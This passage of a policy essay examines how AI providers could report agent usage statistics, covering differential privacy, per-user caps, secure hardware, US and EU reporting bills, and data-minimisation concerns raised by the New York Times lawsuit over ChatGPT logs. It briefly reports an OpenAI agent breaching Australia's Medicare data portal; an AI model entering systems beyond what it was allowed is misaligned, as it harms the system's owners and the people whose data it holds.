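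Repeated publication also uses up the privacy budget. For a user who is active all year, the total ε would be 4 after four quarterly figures, so the provider would have to add more noise to each figure or accept weaker protection.

### Why protecting a user is harder than protecting a conversation

The count above protects everything one user did, while Urania limits only the effect of a single conversation. Liu and colleagues leave the protection of whole users to future work. The study of Gemini image requests by Tucker-Ray and colleagues, which applied Urania to real users' data, has the same limitation.

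*Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) gives the stricter definition, which uses the same inequality but lets D and D′ differ in all of one user's records. This matters because protection weakens as a person's records accumulate. According to *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026), one common method that protects each record with a budget of ε gives a user with K records a budget of Kε, which is a weaker guarantee.

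Tucker-Ray and colleagues kept their total ε at or below 0.04, which is very strong protection for one conversation. For a user with 20 conversations in the data, ε is multiplied by 20 to give 0.8, which is still respectable. If an agent produced 1,000 separate records for one user, ε would be 40, and the formula would allow that user's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of more than 10<sup>17</sup>. The real protection may be stronger, because this calculation generally overstates the privacy loss, but an ε of 40 is not a guarantee anyone could rely on.

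The usual remedy is to cap the number of records kept from each user. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, notes that a cap of one record reduces protecting users to the easier problem of protecting records. For agents, this would change what the trigger measures. In the earlier example, the two irreversible actions in the clerk's six-step invoice session made up 2 per cent of a sample that also included a coding session. If another user did the coding and the provider keeps one random action per user, the clerk counts as much as the programmer, and the expected share rises to nearly 17 per cent.

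A higher cap can still hide heavy use. Among 2,000 users, 1,900 might have agents that take 100 irreversible actions each, and 100 might have agents that take 10,000 each. The true total would be 1.19 million, but a cap of 1,000 would reduce it to 290,000. A cap of 10,000 would keep every action but would require noise with a standard deviation of about 14,000, or 1.2 per cent of the total. For a total this large, the cap of 10,000 is clearly better.

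Someone has to choose the cap without seeing the data. Cheu and colleagues automate the choice by setting the cap near the 83rd percentile of contributions, unless the analyst supplies a value. In the example, that cap would be 100 actions per user, and the total would fall to 200,000. This may suit a company that wants to know how typical people use an app, but it would be a bad choice for a safety trigger because it discards most of the heaviest users' activity.

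Even choosing the cap can leak information. Cheu and colleagues describe an attacker who mixes one person's record with 99 fake ones, arranged so that the real one falls exactly at the 83rd percentile. The cap would then reveal that person's value, so their system also adds randomness when choosing the cap.

A cap also requires the provider to know which records belong to the same user, which it often cannot tell from API traffic. If it treated the bookkeeping firm's account as one user, a cap of 1,000 would discard nearly all the records of the work done for the firm's customers. The alternative is to give each customer a lasting identifier, but the provider would then have to track customers more closely to make the published statistics safer.

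One action can also concern several parties. A timber payment, for example, involves the clerk, the furniture maker and the supplier. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for such shared records, which adds a record to the dataset only if every owner is still below the cap. One busy supplier that reaches the cap could therefore keep many small customers' payments out of the dataset.

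### How secure hardware can prove which code ran

Differential privacy limits what published figures reveal, but users must still trust the company to add the noise and not read the logs. Some designs reduce the need for that trust with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts. This environment is meant to prevent the company that operates the machine from reading the data inside or changing the program. The hardware provides attestation, cryptographic proof of which program is running.

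Cheu and colleagues describe a system of this kind that Google uses in production. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) explain in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* how it analyses recordings from Recorder, a transcription app on Google's Pixel phones. Only users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting take part.

Before uploading a transcript, the phone checks that the service managing the encryption keys runs in secure hardware and that the service's code appears in a public log that nobody can secretly alter. The phone then encrypts the transcript and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process it. The key service releases the decryption key only to those programs, after checking that they too run in secure hardware.

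Inside the protected area, a small Gemma model sorts each transcript into a category such as a reminder or a business meeting. Another program counts the transcripts in each category and adds noise, and Google's analysts receive only the noisy counts. The policy fixes ε and δ and limits how often the system can use each upload. Without that limit, an analyst could ask the same question many times and average the noise away. Analysts can choose what to ask the model, because the noise protects users even if a question is designed to single out one person.

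Google has published the code, so outsiders can compile it and check that the result matches the program named in the log. This is a real advance on a company's promise about its own software, although several weaknesses remain:

- Cheu and colleagues do not protect against side channels, such as the length of an encrypted file or the time a program takes, which can give away information about the data.
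- They assume that the chip's manufacturer is independent of the company running the analysis and does not collude with it.
- Outsiders cannot verify that Google deletes uploads on time.
- Tandon (2026), in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, acknowledges "known attacks on current hardware".

Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* addresses part of this by combining secure hardware with cryptography that reveals only totals, so privacy does not depend on the hardware alone.

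Lagzdin and Ramage describe the Recorder figures as having a "user-level" ε of 1, but Cheu and colleagues say the system treats each upload as a separate privacy unit. Both descriptions can be correct only if each user contributes one upload. Cheu and colleagues plan to let the system combine a person's uploads before it applies the cap.

Scale is another obstacle. Tandon reported in June 2026 that Google's production analyses ran only on ordinary processors, with a 4-billion-parameter model and batches of around 100,000 inputs. A model that small may struggle to judge whether an action in a long agent session was irreversible. Google is working to support faster chips and larger models.

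Agent logs also differ from phone recordings because a phone can encrypt a recording before Google receives it, while a provider usually has to process an agent's request in readable form to answer it. Attestation could prove that a particular program counted the irreversible actions, but it could not by itself prove that the provider had given the program all its logs or had kept no other copy of them.

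### What formal methods lose

The main objection to this view is that mathematical protection removes the details that make usage data valuable. Some of this loss is deliberate, because a method that hides any one person's influence must also hide events that involve very few people. Urania builds a keyword list from private conversations and keeps a term only if its count, after random noise is added, exceeds a threshold. With five terms per conversation, an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, the threshold is 66. If agents in 20 conversations began using a new method of fraud, the term for it would almost certainly not make the list. Clio's aggregation minimum also hides small groups, but Anthropic's enforcement staff can switch it off.

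Other losses come from the design of a particular tool. Chen, Ni and colleagues (*SHIP*, 2026) had an AI system answer factual questions about a set of ChatGPT conversations, using only what each privacy tool had released. With an ε of 1, it answered 6 per cent correctly from Urania's output and 63 per cent from the output of their own tool, SHIP. When they raised ε to 10, which reduces the noise, Urania's score was still only 7 per cent. Noise therefore explains little of the failure, which probably arises because a few keywords per cluster contain too little information to answer detailed questions.

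SHIP does better because it starts from the questions. It identifies the attributes they require, such as the user's task and the requested format, and sorts every conversation into categories for each attribute. It finds common categories in the data and asks a model to suggest others that the noise may have hidden. It then releases an artificial table with roughly the same patterns as the real one. The comparison is tilted in SHIP's favour, since Urania is meant for exploring data without questions in mind. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their answer key has the same three-level structure as SHIP's categories.

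Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) improve on Urania's exploration in *CALLIOPE*. They found that Urania deteriorates quickly when ε is small, because private clustering produces too few sensible groups. Calliope has a model propose topics from a noisy list of common keywords and then sort the conversations into them. When ε is small, it produces broader topics rather than incoherent ones. Running it on over a million short texts cost about $175, compared with $40 for Urania, but a large provider could easily afford that. Calliope still protects only individual documents.

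Formal protection also makes mistakes harder to find. Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not check their classifications against the original conversations, so they treat their results as a guide to direction and rough order, not as precise measurements. Adding noise to a count does not correct a classifier that mislabels 1 per cent of actions, and for a large provider that error could be far bigger than the noise.

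These losses matter less for a trigger than for research. A trigger counts something a regulator has defined in advance, so the provider does not need to discover or describe new categories. For a count in the millions with a sensible cap, the noise is small. Formal methods are much less suited to detecting a kind of misuse that nobody has thought to count.

Sequences of actions are especially difficult to detect. Chen and colleagues tested SHIP on conversations that moved through several topics, and even with an ε of 10 it missed the longer sequences, because almost every long sequence was rare. Agent sessions are often long sequences of actions. A regulator worried about agents that open an invoice, change the supplier's bank details and then pay it would therefore have to name that pattern beforehand and ask providers to count it.

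## The case for giving governments usage figures by law

Clio's privacy layers and differential privacy limit what published usage figures can reveal, but neither requires a company to publish any. A provider that finds a worrying trend in its logs can keep it private, and few outsiders would know enough to ask about it. Supporters of a legal duty therefore argue that governments should be able to demand usage figures, as they already demand companies' accounts and accident reports.

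### Why a provider might stay silent

The argument is that providers have access to more information than governments about how their models are used. A provider can find out how many tool calls its models make, which industries the requests come from and how often it closes accounts for misuse, but a government learns only what the provider chooses to publish, in the provider's own categories. Stein and colleagues note that AI companies have little incentive to share such information, and that outside researchers cannot supply it because they must rely mostly on public sources.

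A trigger gives providers another reason not to publish their usage figures. Suppose the invented 2 per cent rule is in force, and one provider's share of irreversible tool calls rises from 1.9 to 2.1 per cent and stays there. If the provider publishes the figure, it must write a risk assessment and require its deployers to get a person's approval for every payment. The bookkeeping firm might then move to a rival that publishes nothing. A legal duty on all large providers to report their figures removes that disadvantage, because the rival has to report too.

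Economic theory suggests that companies could be led to publish their figures without a legal requirement, but only if people know that the figures exist, can trust them and are free to penalise silence. If customers and regulators then assume the worst about a silent company, the company with the best figures will publish first, the next best will follow, and eventually only the worst will have a reason to stay silent. Figures on agent use meet these conditions poorly. Few customers know that anyone could calculate the share of agents' actions that are irreversible, and one of the voluntary bills now in Congress would forbid federal agencies to hold a company's silence against it.

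Stein and colleagues accept that voluntary requests are less burdensome and more flexible than legal requirements. But they worry that voluntary requests depend on goodwill, so the companies that share the most with a government may not be typical.

Stein and colleagues concede that, even with legal power to demand figures, a government must already know enough to ask for something specific. A provider asked about "agent activity" could truthfully report sessions, users or tool calls, and the three numbers might move in different directions. Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, made a similar point about workplace data at a Senate hearing in July 2026. She asked for standard definitions "so that we compare apples to apples", according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026).

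### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

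The case is good evidence that a government can go months without knowing what an agent did to that government's systems, but much weaker evidence for collecting usage figures. The breach would have been a handful of tool calls among many millions in a quarterly total, and no official reading that total would have noticed it. A duty to report serious incidents within days would have been far more useful.

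Usage figures would help governments judge how worried to be about an incident. One breach in 50 attempts to enter government portals calls for a different response from one in 50 million, but an incident report does not include the number of attempts. Stein and colleagues therefore want governments to link incident reports with usage data.

### What a government could ask for

Stein and colleagues list figures that governments could start requesting, and give a use and a drawback for each. The table shows the figures most relevant to agents.

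| Figure | What it could help a government do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users and total volume of use | Follow the growth of AI and direct research | Coarse, and a survey may be enough |
| Use by industry or region | Find critical sectors that rely too heavily on AI | Competitors learn where a market is open |
| Purpose of requests | Decide which uses to regulate first | Competitors learn this too |
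| Degree of tool use | Judge how far AI can operate by itself | The choice of tools may be a business secret |
| Declined requests and closed accounts | Measure misuse and test safeguards | Companies may look less hard for misuse, and attackers can learn from the figures |
| Anonymised chat logs, with consent | Study over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy, and a biased sample because users know they are sharing |

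Of the items Stein and colleagues list, the degree of tool use is closest to what an agent trigger needs. It is also the only one for which they give no parallel in another industry, so a regulator would have little experience to draw on.

The drawback cited for misuse figures applies to triggers generally. A provider that pays for a better classifier will find more irreversible actions and may cross the 2 per cent level sooner than a rival with a worse one. A regulator could reduce this problem by specifying which classifier providers must use, or by requiring each provider to correct its figure for its classifier's measured error rate.

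Stein and colleagues do not expect any of these numbers to be very useful alone. They base their approach on drug regulation, where the US Food and Drug Administration combines population-wide monitoring with individual doctors' observations and can then add a warning label or take a drug off the market. For AI, they would link data on who has adopted a model, how people use the product and what harm follows.

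Stein and colleagues also suggest that a government could ask for single statistics or arrange a regular supply of data, as Britain's Office for National Statistics has done with payment companies. It could also pass a law like the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the same office require businesses to answer surveys. They recommend requesting one figure, analysing it and judging whether it was useful before deciding what to request next. This is sensible for learning about AI but awkward for a trigger, because a threshold is of little use if the definition of the figure it applies to changes every year.

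*Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), published by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, gives researchers a larger role. It considers three sources of usage data: conversations that users donate, transparency reports that companies write, and direct access to company logs. Donors and companies control what researchers see from the first two sources. Only direct access lets researchers choose their own questions, but it also exposes the most private material. Researchers with access could discover that a provider's definition of "irreversible" was too narrow, but they could not impose a duty on the provider, so a trigger would still need a public authority to enforce it.

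### Bills in Congress

Four proposals in the US Congress would collect data on how people use AI at work. One also covers the safety of frontier models, but the usage data provisions in all four are about jobs and skills. Their privacy clauses could still become a model for other laws.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* would have the Labor Department set up a voluntary programme for AI developers, deployers and other private companies to share anonymised data on "the adoption or use" of AI in the workforce. The department would write uniform definitions and look for ways to correct the bias that arises when only some companies take part, but the bill doesn't list required figures. The data would be confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and the department would normally publish statistics from them at least every six months. Companies could have their names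 on a public list of participants.

Other parts of the bill are compulsory. Federal statisticians would have to add questions to existing surveys, including some about how intensively and how often people use AI. An employer announcing a mass layoff would have to state whether AI was a substantial factor, what type of AI it was and roughly what percentage of the job losses it caused. The bill accepts a good-faith estimate.

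Section 246 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) repeats the PREPARE Act's voluntary programme almost word for word. A separate part of the draft covers frontier models, which it defines by training compute above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In that part, a "substantial modification" means a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new feature, that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This definition is closer to a deployment-based trigger than anything in the workforce sections, but it depends on what the developer changes rather than how much people use the model.

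Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced the U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4476, in April 2026. It is more specific about the data. A company that chose to take part could submit, as far as reasonably feasible:

- how its users' interactions divide among broad tasks such as writing, coding and research
- the same breakdown by state or metropolitan area
- the same breakdown by adult age range
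- changes in these patterns over time.

Every item is a distribution, so a company could report all of them without disclosing how much its customers use AI. None of them distinguishes agents' actions from chats. The bill also leaves out systems that a company designs and markets mainly for its own internal use.

The privacy clauses in S. 4476 are broad. A company may not submit anything it could reasonably link to a person, or any performance data specific to one employer or customer. It must also withhold whatever its contracts or published policies protect from disclosure. Much agent traffic comes from business customers with negotiated contracts, so this last requirement could remove most of the data a safety regulator would want. In the invoice example, a confidentiality term between the provider and the bookkeeping firm would be enough to keep all of the agent's payments out of the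 figures.

OpenAI's support for S. 4476 is some evidence that a large provider finds the terms workable, but the bill covers figures much like those the company already publishes in Signals, so participation would add little burden. The bill's findings also suggest that a federal framework could reduce fragmentation among the states, which would appeal to any company subject to several state laws.

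The U.S. House of Representatives' *AWARE Act* (2026) would amend the law that created the Labor Department to require the Bureau of Labor Statistics to collect "full and complete statistics" on the use of AI at work, starting within 18 months. AI providers would have no new duty to hand over logs. The bill has no privacy clause, so privacy would depend on the confidentiality rules that already bind the bureau. Employers and workers could describe tasks and training that providers never see, but few could count an agent's tool calls.

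None of the four appears to have become law by early December 2026. Roll Call reported support from senators of both parties at a subcommittee hearing on the PREPARE Act. The House Education and Workforce Committee approved the AWARE Act by 19 votes to 14 in June, with only one Democrat in favour (CHRO Association, *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts*). The sponsors of the Great American AI Act released it as a discussion draft on 4 June to get comments before formally introducing it (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*). In July, its lead sponsor introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

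All of these bills have little time left to pass. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. A new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers, according to Littler's *Policy Week in Review* (2026). Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

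### Duties that already exist

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require providers of general-purpose models to hand over their technical documentation and any further information it needs to assess whether they are complying with the Act. It can fine a provider that refuses or gives misleading answers. The Commission could probably use this power to get some usage figures, such as the number of registered business users, because that number affects whether a model counts as a systemic risk. But it has to make a request and state its purpose each time, so Article 91 does not produce the regular series of figures that a quarterly trigger needs.

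Stein and colleagues also point to Article 72, on the data that providers must track after release, and Article 73, on serious incidents. Both articles apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring. An agent that pays invoices would not usually count as high-risk.

California's SB 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. The reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and may not contain personal information. This duty is modest, but it comes closer than the federal bills to providing the data for a trigger, because the event is easy to define, the company's own software produces it, and a public body receives the count every year. The law does not set a level of referrals at which further duties apply.

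New York's legislature has passed a wider measure for employers, the AI Labor Information Act, which would require publicly traded corporations and businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on their use of AI. The reports would cover jobs lost and created, human oversight of AI systems and AI's use with sensitive personal data, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). The governor had not signed it by late August. Congress Docket's *A bill to require reports regarding artificial intelligence-related job impacts* describes a federal Senate bill, S. 3108, that would require publicly traded companies to report AI-related job impacts. The results would go to Congress within 60 days of the end of each quarter.

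In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report on the AI models they were developing, but not on how customers used finished models. Companies would have reported every quarter on models they were training, or planned to train, with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including their safety test results and security measures. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the department never put the rule into force.

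| Measure | Who supplies the data | Must they? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 | Providers of general-purpose models | Yes, on request | Law |
| California SB 243 | Companion-chatbot companies | Yes, yearly | Law, with reports from July 2027 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Larger employers | Yes, yearly | Passed, unsigned in late August 2026 |
| S. 3108 | Publicly traded companies | Yes, quarterly | Senate bill |
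| PREPARE Act, layoff notices | Employers | Yes, for mass layoffs | Senate bill |
| PREPARE Act, data sharing | AI developers, deployers and others | No | Senate bill |
| S. 4476 | AI providers and business customers | No | Senate bill |
| Great American AI Act, section 246 | AI developers, deployers and others | No | House discussion draft |
| AWARE Act | Whoever answers the bureau's surveys | The bill adds no duty to answer | House bill, through committee |

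The compulsory measures in the table mostly concern jobs, single incidents or one narrow event, while those that would draw on providers' general usage data are voluntary. None of the measures would give a regulator a regular, compulsory count of what agents do.

### Whether statistics-only data can set off a trigger

If Congress passed the PREPARE Act and providers agreed to share their percentage of irreversible tool calls, the bill would let officials use the data "exclusively for statistical purposes". It would bar them from using the data for regulatory enforcement or any antitrust action. Existing US law defines a statistical purpose as describing or analysing groups without identifying the people or organisations in them. It treats regulatory action that affects an identifiable respondent as a non-statistical purpose.

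A trigger aimed at one company would therefore be unlawful. If the Labor Department ordered a provider to file a risk assessment because its figure had reached 2.1 per cent, the department would be using the provider's own answer against it. Passing the figure to a safety regulator for the same purpose would break the same rule.

A trigger based on a published national total has a better chance. Governments often attach legal consequences to statistics they collect in confidence. In the United States, for example, extra weeks of unemployment benefit can become available when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. That rate relies partly on a household survey, and officials may not use a household's answers against it. Congress could require every large provider to file a risk assessment once the national share of irreversible actions passed 2 per cent. No single provider's answer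 would determine how the government treated that provider.

The PREPARE Act does not settle whether its ban on enforcement also covers totals calculated from the shared data, and a company could argue that it does. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that allows published statistics to trigger a duty.

The practical problems are harder to fix. A national total can hide the company that a regulator most needs to find. Take three providers:

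| Provider | Tool calls in the quarter | Irreversible share | Irreversible calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 million | 0.8% | 480,000 |
| B | 30 million | 0.8% | 240,000 |
| C | 10 million | 5% | 500,000 |
| Total | 100 million | 1.22% | 1,220,000 |

Provider C is at two and a half times the trigger level, yet the national figure is well below it. C's share would have to reach 12.8 per cent before the national figure reached 2 per cent. Because the programme is voluntary, C could also leave, and the published figure would then fall to 0.8 per cent.

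Confidentiality is also difficult with so few large providers. If only two took part, each could subtract its own numbers from the total and learn the other's. Statistical agencies usually withhold a figure in that situation, which would leave the trigger with no data.

S. 4476 does not expressly ban using the figures for enforcement. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics would run the programme, and if it collected the figures under a pledge of confidentiality, existing law would restrict their use in much the same way as a ban. The bill also prevents the department from attributing published data to any company. A provider that disliked the consequences of submitting figures could stop doing so.

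Reporting under S. 4476 would also be slow, because companies could submit only information at least 91 days old. If irreversible actions rose on 1 January and stayed high for two quarters, the second quarter's data could not reach the department before 29 September, almost nine months after the rise began.

Companies answer more candidly when the statistics they provide cannot be used for enforcement against them, and some would not take part otherwise. Removing the ban on such use from a voluntary programme would therefore probably produce less data and no working trigger.

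Collecting the data twice is a better solution. Stein and colleagues mention that Britain's statistics office receives anonymised data from payment companies, while the Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, monitors how reliable those companies' services are. For agents, a government could likewise have a statistical agency collect broad data under strict confidentiality and a safety regulator require the one figure its rule depends on. The statistics could still help the regulator decide whether 2 per cent was a sensible level, since the PREPARE Act allows analysis of a group.

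### Trade secrets, free speech and cost

Apart from fear of state surveillance, the main objections to compulsory reporting concern business secrets, compelled speech and expense.

The objection about trade secrets is strong against detailed breakdowns, which would show rivals where a provider was gaining customers, but weak against the invented trigger, which needs only one percentage and its error rate from each provider, sent in confidence. However, Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests have come into conflict with public safety where governments have promised full confidentiality for monitoring after a product's release. They also suggest that limited publication might encourage competition. A regulator could publish each company's figure after a year, when it would be less useful to rivals but would still let the public judge whether the regulator had acted.

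The free-speech objection applies mainly in the United States, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. This limit already affects AI bills. In November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users about inaccurate answers, although the legislature had passed it almost unanimously. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that she thought the bill might violate free-speech protections because it also covered artistic and expressive material. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill on constitutional grounds.

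A law requiring companies to send a regulator a confidential count is easier to defend in court than one requiring them to show every user a warning. US courts generally allow governments to require plain factual disclosures from businesses, but are more suspicious when a company has to express a view. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech, because the reports would have revealed the companies' opinions on contentious questions. The number of payments an agent made is a fact, but calling an action "harmful" is closer to an opinion, so a legislature worried about lawsuits should choose an indicator like irreversibility and define it in the rule.

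The cost of reporting depends on who has to do it. Judging by Clio's running costs, the computing is cheap for a large provider. Lawyers, engineers and staff to answer the regulator's questions would cost far more, but still little for a company of that size. The government would need money too. The PREPARE Act would authorise $7 million for its data-sharing programme over fiscal years 2026 to 2030, and a regulator that had to question companies' figures would probably need more. Stein and colleagues warn that if companies paid for the monitoring themselves, its quality could suffer without the right incentives.

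Small deployers have a stronger objection. The bookkeeping firm may have no one to compile a quarterly return, even though its records are more informative than the provider's. A law could exempt firms below a certain size, as New York's bill does for most businesses with 50 or fewer employees, but the regulator would then depend on the provider's less complete logs.

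## The case for keeping fewer records of what people do with AI

Published totals, added noise and reports to a regulator all start from logs, and some civil-liberties groups and privacy scholars object to the logs themselves. Reporting that 0.8 per cent of tool calls were irreversible harms nobody, but a provider that counts from stored records must hold Maret's timber invoice, her supplier's bank details and her clerk's instructions until it has finished. Until then, other people can obtain those records for reasons unrelated to agent safety. Clio's filters and differential privacy do not prevent this.

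The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argued in December 2025 that if a company holds large amounts of user data, "law enforcement (and private litigants) will eventually seek it out". Pfefferkorn (2025) makes the same point in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*: "if you keep it, they will come". Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, lists four ways a stored conversation can reach outsiders: the provider refers it to the police, the state compels its release, an opponent obtains it in a lawsuit, or someone steals it.

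Companies also find new uses for the data they hold. According to Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* (2025), six leading US companies feed users' inputs back into their models. Jennifer King, the study's lead author, answered "Absolutely yes" when asked whether users should worry about their privacy.

Agents increase the amount of user data an AI company could hold. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports a warning from Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology that tools connected to email or a browser may have access to private messages, screenshots and login credentials. A chatbot has information about Maret's late payment only if she mentions it, but her bookkeeping agent can read the whole ledger.

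These critics propose data minimisation, which means collecting and keeping no more personal data than a stated purpose requires. EFF wants legislators to require this of AI companies. One practical advantage is that no court can order a company to hand over text it never kept.

### How a copyright case reached strangers' conversations

On 27 December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had trained AI models on millions of its articles without permission. The newspaper asked for users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced its journalism.

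In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, in a separate store, every output log it would normally have deleted. *For Survivors Using Chatbots, Delete Doesn't Always Mean Deleted* (Torek, 2025) explained that this included chats users had deleted and "Temporary Chat" conversations, which people choose because they leave no history. In an article that Currier (2025) excerpted, Tori Noble of EFF called the order "badly misguided" and pointed out that 19 US states and the EU protect a right to delete personal data. The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. It had never affected API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI stored none of their text.

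A separate dispute concerned which logs OpenAI had to hand over. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI's own account of the case. The demand later shrank to 20 million, which OpenAI sampled at random from conversations dated December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered to search this sample and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs, but on 7 November 2025 Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million.

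Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that satisfied the judge: cutting the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and issuing a protective order that limited how the parties could use the material. According to OpenAI, she also relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million conversations in another lawsuit, so one company's disclosure made it easier to order another's.

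Judge Wang refused to reconsider in December, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in early January 2026. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. That brought the total to 108 million.

The logs are still in dispute. In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversations and hiding its search tools for two years, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also allege that OpenAI already had 78 million de-identified conversations, which it had used internally to study copyright infringement, according to Sizov's 2026 report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. In early November, the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the case could end without a trial (Rijo,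 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

The case is strong evidence that stored conversations can reach people the users never expected to see them. Almost all the users in the sample had no connection to the dispute. There is no public evidence that the plaintiffs identified any of them, although the law firm Anderson Kill considers it unclear how thoroughly OpenAI removed identifying details.

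It is weaker evidence against measuring use. ChatGPT keeps a history so that users can return to old chats, and most of those 20 million conversations would have existed even if OpenAI had never published a statistic. The sample also left out business and API customers, so it contained nothing like the bookkeeping agent's traffic. The alleged collection of 78 million is more relevant, because OpenAI would have built it to measure something. A trigger adds to the danger mainly if it makes providers keep records they would otherwise delete, for example by requiring them to store every tool call for a year in case a regulator wants to check the count.

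### What governments have asked for

In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal search warrant for user data from OpenAI. According to Pfefferkorn, an undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations had been talking to the administrator of several child-abuse websites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and repeated some of his prompts and its replies. The government did not know his name, so it asked OpenAI whose account contained those exchanges. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet of data.

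Pfefferkorn thinks this warrant was properly limited, because the prompts and replies were so specific that they could point to only one account. But the method worries her, because a company that can find one person by a prompt can probably list everyone who entered it. If the prompt were about abortion or a protest, that list could include many people. An equivalent demand about agents might cover every customer whose agent had paid a particular charity.

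Google's experience supports her concern. After it began answering warrants for data on everyone who had been near a certain place, such warrants grew to more than a quarter of all those it received in the United States, according to Pfefferkorn (2026) in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with them.

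Requests to AI companies are rising quickly from a low base. These figures come from the companies' own reports. "Content" means prompts and responses, and "non-content" means details such as a customer's name.

| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | 71 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 309 |
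| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 22 |

The number of government requests to OpenAI grew elevenfold in 18 months. However, more than a billion people use its models each week, so 794 requests is less than one per million users. The requests also appear narrow so far. In the second half of 2025, the 62 requests that led OpenAI to disclose content covered 84 accounts. These figures show that governments now seek evidence from AI companies, but not that governments are collecting conversations in bulk.

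### What US and European law allow

In the United States, the main statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and responses are the "contents" of electronic communications under the Act, so the police need a warrant to get them. The government's warrant application to OpenAI cited the same Act, although she concedes that the government agent may have copied the wording from a template. Details such as a customer's name have less protection, and investigators can often get them with a subpoena.

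The law firm Perkins Coie considers it an open question whether the Constitution also protects prompts. In a related case, *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court held on 29 June 2026 that police conduct a search when they get a phone's location history from a company (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy*, 2026). It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in that case was reasonable. The ruling makes similar protection for chatbot records more likely, but Pfefferkorn had predicted that whichever side lost would try to limit the decision to location data.

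*From Prompt to Production*, an article for Colorado lawyers, predicts that courts will hold that private litigants cannot use a civil subpoena to force an AI company to release a user's chats. Such a holding would not have protected ChatGPT's users in the Times case, where OpenAI was itself the defendant.

US law restricts the sharing of statistics much less than the sharing of individual records. The Stored Communications Act does not stop a provider from analysing its own records, but it forbids companies that serve the public from volunteering a customer's records to the government, with exceptions such as emergencies. A provider that gave a regulator Maret's tool calls without a legal order could therefore break the law, while a national total would almost certainly be outside the ban because it does not concern any particular customer. California's privacy law similarly excludes aggregate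 information that nobody could reasonably link to a person or household.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes data minimisation a legal principle. It generally stops companies from using personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one, but it treats statistics as a compatible purpose if the company applies suitable safeguards. The results must be aggregate, and nobody may use them to make decisions about a particular person. Within those limits, the statistics could trigger a rule that requires a provider to write a risk assessment, but the provider could not use them to suspend Maret's account.

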